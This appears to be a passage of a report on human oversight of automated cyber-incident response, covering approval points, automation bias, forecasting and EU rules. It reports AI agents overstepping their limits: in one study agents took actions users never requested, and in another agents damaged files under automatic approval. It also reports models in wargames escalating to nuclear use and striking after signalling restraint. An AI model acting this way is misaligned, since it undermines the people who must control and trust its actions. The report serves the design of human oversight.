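The missing number often does not matter. If the bad outcome would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.13%, and few people would claim that the chance of a political crisis after cutting off a region's fuel is lower than that. If it would cost $2 million, the threshold is 65%, and the software should probably act. The calculation is useful even without good data because it shows which decisions would change if the estimate were off by a few percentage points.

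### Language models in the role of governments

If real cases are too rare, a company might simulate them by having a language model play the regulator or the foreign ministry. The closest experiments are crisis games, in which models make decisions for governments in military or diplomatic confrontations.

Early results were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict.

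*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models agreed with the experts on about half of the actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and how aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out the players' discussion or simply state the players' actions.

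The models in that study also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. This may be the most serious weakness for a company, because it needs to know how a particular minister will react, and the minister's history with the company may determine the reaction.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

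The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from minor ones to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Real governments make concessions and accept apologies, as Australia's government did within days of OpenAI's apology. A company that used such a model to play a foreign ministry would probably overestimate the danger.

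*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is newer still and is the largest study. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers in total.

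On questions about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Seven of the eight models chose those options most often when advising North Korea. That may be sound strategy or a stereotype, and the study has no correct answers for determining which. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

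Models may be steadier on ordinary questions, such as whether a data protection authority will issue a warning or a fine, than on questions about a nuclear crisis. In Jensen's results, the eight models answered almost identically when asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Jensen compared the models with real governments facing the same choice, so their results don't show how well models predict real decisions.

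A security team that asks a model once how a ministry will react gets only one of a wide range of answers the model could have given. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options, varying the country and checking whether the options leave out an answer the model would have given. The team could do all of this in minutes. Agreement across the runs would show that the model was consistent, but its answers could still be wrong.

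### AI forecasters and political questions

Forecasting tournaments are a better test of prediction, because the organisers score each forecast against what happened. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the AI entrants are usually general language models with added software that leads them through a long research process.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, people were still ahead, and it projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centre construction,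 which is close to the kind of political reaction a technology company would want to predict.

In the most recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI entrant.

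ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

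Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same caveat. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, which are based on forecasts from current professionals and also show almost no gap.

A second criticism matters more for incident response. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by repeating a price that is already a good estimate, but no such price exists for whether a particular regulator will be angry with a particular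 company.

AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on clearly worded political questions that resolve within a few months. They are also much faster and cheaper. Human superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. An incident team could ask at three in the morning whether a head of government is likely to publicly criticise their company within 30 days, and have a respectable answer within minutes.

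### From a good forecast to a good decision

A strong tournament record does not show that a forecaster can tell 1% from 5%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, which Canale used to check models' confidence. If each event in a set has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who always answers 5% will score worse than one who always answers 1% by an average of only 0.0016, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two forecasters would score almost the same, even though one forecast would lead to shutting down the pipeline and the other to waiting.

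Fines and lawsuits can take years, which adds to the uncertainty. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI forecasts would stay reliable on vaguer questions with longer horizons.

Choosing a response also requires a forecast for each option. A company deciding whether to phone a ministry today or write next week needs to predict how the ministry would react to each, but it will do only one, so the other forecast can't be checked. The decision depends on the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, which forecasting tournaments don't test because they score only predictions of what will happen. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting events and poor at estimating that difference without anyone noticing.

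Reactions are also harder to predict because they depend on how the company words its message. The Australian prime minister called OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach unacceptable, then called it very constructive after the company apologised, though the intrusion itself had not changed. A forecast made on the first day would have had to predict the apology, its timing and how frank it would be. A company choosing among two channels, three dates and five drafts has 30 possible versions of a single notification. If each version needed 181 past cases, the company would need more than 5,000.

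Outsiders also adapt to what they expect a responder to do. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models because its opponents learned that it would hold back, so they escalated freely. When the scenario had a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games, partly because its opponents still expected restraint based on past behaviour that no longer predicted what it would do.

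An attacker could exploit an automatic shutdown in the same way. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts like the pipeline's are real. Criminals who want a fuel shortage learn the rule and plant convincing false signs that trigger another 50 alerts, which lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6. The expected gain from speed falls to $1.2 million and the expected cost of a wrongful shutdown rises to $2 million, so the software should no longer act alone, even if nobody outside reacts. An estimate of p from past alerts would still be 0.9. An operator can keep its thresholds secret, but attackers can discover them by testing. People are predictable too, and an intruder who knows that the only approver is asleep at night will attack then.

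Finally, someone has to decide whose losses count. The $50 million in the example could include only the company's fines and lost customers, or also the wages of drivers who could not get to work and the harm to patients whose ambulances were late. The threshold for q is 26% if the narrow total is $5 million, and 0.26% if the wide total is $500 million. With the same forecast of 5%, the software should act alone in the first case and wait in the second. More data cannot settle which total to use, because the disagreement is about what the company owes to people who are not its customers. Directors or legislators have to decide that before software can apply the answer.

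### What modelling does well

Modelling is most useful where a wrong answer does little harm. A language model can list who might react to a proposed action, and a person can strike out an irrelevant name in seconds. For a pipeline shutdown, a decent list would include airports, ambulance services, fuel hauliers and state governors, and none of these appear in the security logs. The instability that Jensen and colleagues measured is a defect in a forecast, but it helps in making a list because a team can run the question five times and combine the results.

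Payne's games also suggest that models are better at identifying a danger than at estimating how likely it is. Before one of GPT-5.2's surprise attacks, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it then predicted another threat rather than an attack. A person reading that remark would still have known that a real strike was possible.

Comparing options is often easier than putting a probability on each outcome. Suppose, in an invented case, that the pipeline's software could cut the links between the office and control networks while the fuel kept flowing. Doing so avoids $1.2 million of the $2 million loss if the alert is real, costs $200,000 if it is false, and carries a 0.1% chance of the $50 million outcome. Its expected gain over waiting is $1.01 million. Automatic shutdown gains $800,000 if the extra chance of the $50 million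 outcome is 1%, and loses $1.2 million if it is 5%. Cutting the links is better in both cases, so the operator does not need to know which figure is right. Automatic shutdown would be better only if the chance were below about 0.6%.

Before an incident, a model can vary the uncertain numbers and search for options that do well across the range. Hugging Face's option of asking OpenAI privately was of this kind, because it was safe under every likely explanation of the evidence.

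Acting out an incident can also produce predictions. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident, some of them possibly playing outsiders, while an organiser feeds in new events, such as a call from a journalist. Kesten Green tested this kind of role-playing in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), using six conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. People who only read about a conflict predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time, and game theorists did so 37% of the time. Forecasts taken from groups who acted out the parties were right 64% of the time.

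Six conflicts is a small sample, and picking the right decision from a short list is easier than estimating a 2.6% chance. Still, the result supports having someone play the regulator rather than asking a panel what the regulator might do. The person playing the role has to respond to what the company tells them, so an exercise can compare two drafts of the same notification. Language models could play the outsiders many times at little cost, though the crisis games suggest that they would escalate too readily and fail to reproduce a particular official's habits.

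An organisation can learn more from its exercises by writing down predictions before each one and before each real notification. Staff can check a prediction such as "The authority will ask for the logs within a week". A company that notifies authorities 30 times a year would have 180 scored predictions in six years. Most would concern routine reactions, the kind that software might eventually handle.

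People have no more data on rare cases than the models do. A general counsel who puts the chance of a diplomatic row at 1%, for example, has no more pipeline shutdowns to draw on than a model has. Subject knowledge may also help less than one would expect. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts in fields such as nuclear war and pandemics were about as accurate overall as superforecasters on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

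A person can sometimes ask instead of predicting. Someone who knows an official at the ministry can call and ask how the government would take the news, and may get a franker answer than software would. The call takes time, and it also begins the notification, because the official then knows that something has happened.

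## Putting a person at the decision: who decides, how fast and how well

Someone deciding on a response can phone an official, ask a colleague or change the plan. But in many approvals, the person only reads a recommendation at night and clicks a button, which may add delay without judgement. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that a company can automate its whole investigation and "still have the response sitting with one person waiting to approve it". In Canale's simulation, containment with human review took about three times as long as automatic containment, a delay that is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves some of the decisions.

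### What reviewers add to a machine's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional security analysts for it. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI agent that Microsoft sells, a second received the emails in the agent's order without its verdicts, and a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one labelling a phishing email harmless and one labelling a harmless email phishing.

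When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group, who worked unaided. When it labeled a harmless email malicious, 54% agreed, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake, a difference that could be due to chance.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 14% of the emails it had rightly cleared, compared with 35% in the control group. Per queue, showing the verdicts led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks. On these figures, analysts should see the verdict unless a missed attack is at least 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Showing it may make sense for routine email, but probably not for closing an incident that could involve patient records.

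Bono concludes that having analysts review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping this review saves time, but then nobody would catch the attacks the agent wrongly cleared, and Canale found that a model can miss many attacks by closing alerts. A security team could instead have analysts judge a small random sample of cleared cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

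Specialists can also follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice 29 times. Time pressure made the errors that followed wrong advice larger, but not more frequent.

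Automation bias seems to be weaker when people have a reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Effort also matters, since participants in a 2,784-person experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

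Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identify a military target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. But the two groups may have differed before the cadets were trained, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference.

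None of these experiments tested whether reviewers could predict how a regulator or a foreign ministry would react, although that knowledge is what would justify waiting for a reviewer. The phishing experiment suggests that reviewers who see only the software's evidence and verdict will repeat many of its mistakes.

### How consistently people decide the same case

If two competent managers would decide the same case differently, the outcome depends on who is on call. At a 2025 conference, 100 security leaders voted on each decision in a simulated ransomware attack, according to Cyera's *Data in the Crosshairs* (2025). When the attack began, 96% chose to isolate the affected systems. On the ransom, 44% refused to pay, 43% wanted to delay while checking the attackers' claims, and 6% would have paid at once. Two leaders picked at random would have agreed about 92% of the time on isolation,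 but only about 38% on the ransom.

The organisers then told them that the attackers did not have the regulated personal data they claimed to have, and that clean backups were available, and 91% refused to pay. Cyera sells software that finds such facts, and these facts made refusing easy. But the change suggests that much of the disagreement came from missing information.

Lawyers and compliance staff are divided too. In a survey of 150 of them by the law firm Arthur Cox, 44% said they would support paying a ransom if it were legal and economically viable, and 56% said they would not (Law Society of Ireland, *Divided opinions on ransomware response*, 2023). In *Your decision* (Muhly and Leo, 2024), most of 315 senior Swiss professionals playing the role of chief executive said they would report the attack and refuse to pay, though their real behaviour may differ.

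People can still disagree when they have more time and a fuller file. In a Polish examination, 232 candidates for judicial office had six and a half hours to sentence a defendant from the same file of more than 100 pages. Their sentences ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. The University of Cambridge describes this research, by its doctoral student Uhl and Justin Pickett, as evidence that judges vary wildly even on identical cases.

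Organisations should therefore settle what they can before an incident, such as whether they would ever pay a ransom. They can then prepare whoever is on call for the decisions that remain.

### Naming the decision-maker and a deputy

A security lead on shift can answer within minutes but may know little about customers or governments. An executive knows more about them and has more authority, but may be harder to reach at night. Seniority alone is a poor reason to choose someone. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) analysed 208 sessions of a security decision game with 948 players, including board-level decision-makers, risk analysts and security experts, and found that no group made significantly better decisions than the others.

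It makes sense to give the decision to someone who can learn the diplomatic, reputational and regulatory facts in time and has the authority to act on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. By the same reasoning, a security chief whose team missed an intrusion should not decide alone whether it was material.

The table gives an illustrative set of approval points, the steps at which automated response stops until a named person decides.

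| Decision | Who decides, and the deputy | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock thousands of customer accounts | Customer service duty manager; security shift lead | 10 minutes | Keep asking customers for a second proof of identity |
| Shut down an industrial control system | Control-room supervisor; second supervisor on shift | 5 minutes | Keep the control network cut off from the office network |
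| Report a personal data breach | Privacy officer; outside lawyer | 12 hours before the legal deadline | Send the authority a provisional report |
| Tell a foreign government that the company's own agent entered its system | Executive responsible for government relations; general counsel | 12 hours | The security shift lead phones that country's cyber agency and reads an agreed text |
| Pay a ransom | Chief executive and one director; board chair | Set by the executives | Do not pay |
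| Judge whether an incident is material | Disclosure committee; chief financial officer | Without unreasonable delay | No safe default, so keep calling |

The materiality decision needs the longest list of deputies, because it is the only one without a safe default.

A deputy makes a large difference at night. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. Adding a deputy cuts the chance that nobody answers in that time from 20% to 4%. A third person cuts it to 0.8%, provided no shared cause, such as a phone failure or a company party, keeps all three from answering.

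When a decision can wait, a second approver may be worth the delay. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two versions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Either the second person reviews the first person's decision, or both decide without seeing each other's answer. Deciding separately suits a ransom payment or a public accusation, where the second person might otherwise defer to the first.

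### Agreeing what the machine may do without asking

Each approval takes some of the decision-maker's attention, so an organisation should authorise actions in advance where it can. But people are reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and the third wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

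The third group could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that had to approve each action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules.

Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake, and security staff may be stricter than these participants. Still, managers who write "refer to a person" beside every difficult action have not decided anything in advance. They should have to state what they expect the person to know that isn't available to the software.

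Cormack (2022), in *The future of automated incident response*, distinguishes approving an action beforehand from correcting it soon afterwards. Correction is usually enough when staff can undo the action before anyone outside notices. Slankamenac suggests that leaders should also accept in advance that perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions will be wrong and someone will have to reverse them.

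A written authorisation should name the action, the conditions, the person who signed it and an expiry date. It should also cap the action at a set rate, such as 20 laptops an hour, in case an attacker triggers the response deliberately. The cap should be set in the software's access rights as well as its instructions, because Slankamenac expects a model to follow instructions only "probably".

### Holding the attack while a person decides

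A holding step slows or stops an attack for long enough to reach the person who decides what to do. It should be easy to undo, preserve the evidence and go almost unnoticed outside the organisation. A good holding step limits the damage the attacker can do while the organisation waits for that person.

Holding steps, such as blocking an address, also carry risks. An intruder who notices the block may start destroying files or switch to another route. The time limit should therefore depend on how long the step is likely to work, and the software needs permission to do more if the step fails.

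### What the decision-maker sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Similarly, a manager asked to approve "disable route 14" could not tell from the request that 40 hospitals would stop receiving test results.

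A one-page brief can describe the proposed action and its effects in ordinary words. It can then list the evidence, the missing facts and who may know each one, the outsiders affected, and what will happen if nobody answers. Rejecting the proposal should take no more effort than approving it.

The brief can show the software's recommendation immediately or only after the person has recorded an initial view. Showing it immediately is faster and suits decisions due within minutes. EDPS suggests that delaying it can reduce automation bias, so a delay suits reporting decisions, where the deadline is hours away.

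People should also be able to change the proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product with two kinds of approval. One asks the user to confirm an action, and the other returns control so that a person can change the action's details or add context.

### An intrusion at a medical laboratory at 2 a.m.

A hypothetical laboratory company sends blood test results to 40 hospitals. Early on a Wednesday, an intruder takes over the account that delivers them. The software proposes cutting the connection to every hospital, because the intruder might alter results as well as steal them.

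| Time | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Detects the account copying patient records to an unfamiliar address | |
| 02:11 | Blocks the address, ends the intruder's session, copies the server's disk and starts checking each outgoing result against the testing machine's own record | |
| 02:12 | Phones the duty operations manager and sends the brief | The manager does not answer. |
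| 02:17 | Phones the deputy, who runs the night laboratory | The deputy answers at 02:19 and reads the brief. |
| 02:22 | Keeps results flowing and watches for new copying | The deputy calls the hospitals' shared night desk and learns that six have urgent cases. |
| 02:33 | Cuts the connection to all 40 hospitals on the deputy's order | Laboratory staff start phoning urgent results to the six. |
| 07:00 | Gives the privacy officer a draft breach report | The privacy officer takes over the reporting decision. |

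The deputy took the action the software had proposed, but first arranged another way for urgent results to arrive. The security data did not show which hospitals had patients waiting, and the holding step made it safer to take 14 minutes to find out.

Decisions about the press, the attacker's identity and the breach report can wait until morning. If the company cautiously counts the GDPR's 72 hours from the first alert, the report is due at 02:10 on Saturday, and the privacy officer should plan to send it on Friday.

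If nobody had answered by 02:40, the software would have kept the holding step in place and called a third person. If copying had resumed or a result had failed its check, the software would have cut the connection, as authorised in advance, and sent each hospital an agreed message with a number to call. A missing result usually prompts someone to phone the laboratory, but a doctor may act on a false one.

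The company could instead have set the software to cut the connection at 02:40 regardless. That would be simpler and would protect better against an intruder the checks missed, but every unanswered call would then disrupt 40 hospitals, even when the holding step was working.

### Signs that approval has stopped working

A very high approval rate is a warning that reviewers may be deferring to the software, but it may only mean that the software is usually right. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are judging for themselves.

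Comparing rejections with known mistakes is more informative. Suppose audits show that 2% of an organisation's automated recommendations are wrong. If managers reject only 0.5% of all recommendations, they catch at most a quarter of the mistakes.

Response times can show when reviewers are not reading the briefs they approve. A 300-word brief takes more than a minute to read, so someone who approves it in eight seconds has not read it. If this happens mostly late in a shift, the organisation is probably sending reviewers too many requests. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends measuring reaction times and limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a shift.

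A reviewer may also lack the authority to disagree with the software, a problem that is harder to see in its logs. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. An organisation can check for this problem by counting how often its decision-makers have to ask someone else's permission, and by asking them privately what happened after they last said no.

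It should also measure how long messages go unopened, including at weekends. One test message sent at night could have shown how slowly Services Australia read the mailbox that OpenAI used.

### Testing the arrangement with drills

A security team can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong recommendations, as long as the software cannot carry them out and the test does not distract staff from a real attack. EDPS gives the example of airport X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fake threats and then shows screeners whether they noticed them.

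Even a few planted mistakes can help show how well a reviewer catches errors. In Bono's experiment, analysts missed 46% of the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts. A reviewer who missed planted mistakes at that rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

Other drills should test the procedure itself. An organiser can call the duty manager at 3 a.m. without warning, or ask the manager not to answer, to see whether the deputy responds and the default works. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing people without the automated system, which shows whether they could still do the work if it failed.

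To measure consistency, an organiser can ask several possible decision-makers to answer the same case separately before discussing it. If they disagree, the organiser can supply one missing fact at a time. The brief should include any facts that bring their answers into agreement. If they still disagree, the board may need to settle a question of policy.

Drills also show whether people follow rules they have already agreed. In crisis exercises run by the training company Immersive Labs, 18% of government teams paid the ransom despite instructions not to, according to SC Magazine's *Human factor in ransomware response examined*. The company sells such exercises, so it benefits from alarming results, but any organisation can test its own teams the same way.

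A useful scenario should also change halfway through. In *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, players tended to ignore new information and not question their earlier decisions. *Decisions & Disruptions 2* (2023) describes an exercise that puts senior managers and response teams under time, resource and political pressure and records each decision. An organiser can use this record to see who changed their decisions when the situation changed.

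### What NIS2 and the AI Act require of people

Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management body, usually its board, to approve the organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). Board members must take training, and each country must make it possible to hold the board liable for breaches. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for board members.

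Article 20 requires the board to approve measures for handling incidents, but it does not require a person to approve every response. A board could meet much of this duty by approving a list of actions authorised in advance, reading drill results and correcting what failed. A board that never learned which actions its security products take by default would be harder to defend.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric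 data, such as their faces.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

Much incident response software will remain outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that only monitors an energy grid's networks for cyberattacks and alerts security staff. It includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. But it also excludes a very similar anomaly detector whose findings an operator checks, so the boundary is unclear. A company whose security software can shut down physical equipment should not assume the exclusion applies.

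The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 for focusing on the maker of the system, although automation bias also depends on how the customer uses it. A maker that provides a stop button cannot make sure that the customer's night manager has time to think or permission to press it. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

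### Answering for a decision that a machine would make better

Someone can be accountable for a decision without being good at making it. In Bono's experiment, the agent judged all 93 of the original emails correctly, while the control group missed about a fifth of the malicious emails and more than half of its alarms were false. An organisation with that agent would gain little by having a manager judge each email again. The organisation still needs someone to answer for the results, but that person can do so by choosing the agent, setting its limits, checking samples of its work and being able to switch it off.

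A decision to report to investors or accuse a government still needs a person who can explain it, even if a machine would forecast the reaction better. That person can use the machine's forecast, but should record which facts were decisive and why. For ransoms, the Law Society of Ireland's *Ransomware* says an organisation must be able to show later that its decision was informed, proportionate and properly documented.

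The organisation should record why people overrule the software and compare the results where it can. If a manager overrules it because a hospital has patients waiting, the software may need access to that information. If overrides based on instinct usually turn out worse than the original recommendation, managers should have less freedom to make them, even though they remain accountable.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using human reviewers as scapegoats when a system fails. A manager who had eight seconds, no relevant facts and no authority to refuse could not have prevented a bad decision. Responsibility for that decision should go to whoever designed the approval point and to the board that accepted the design.
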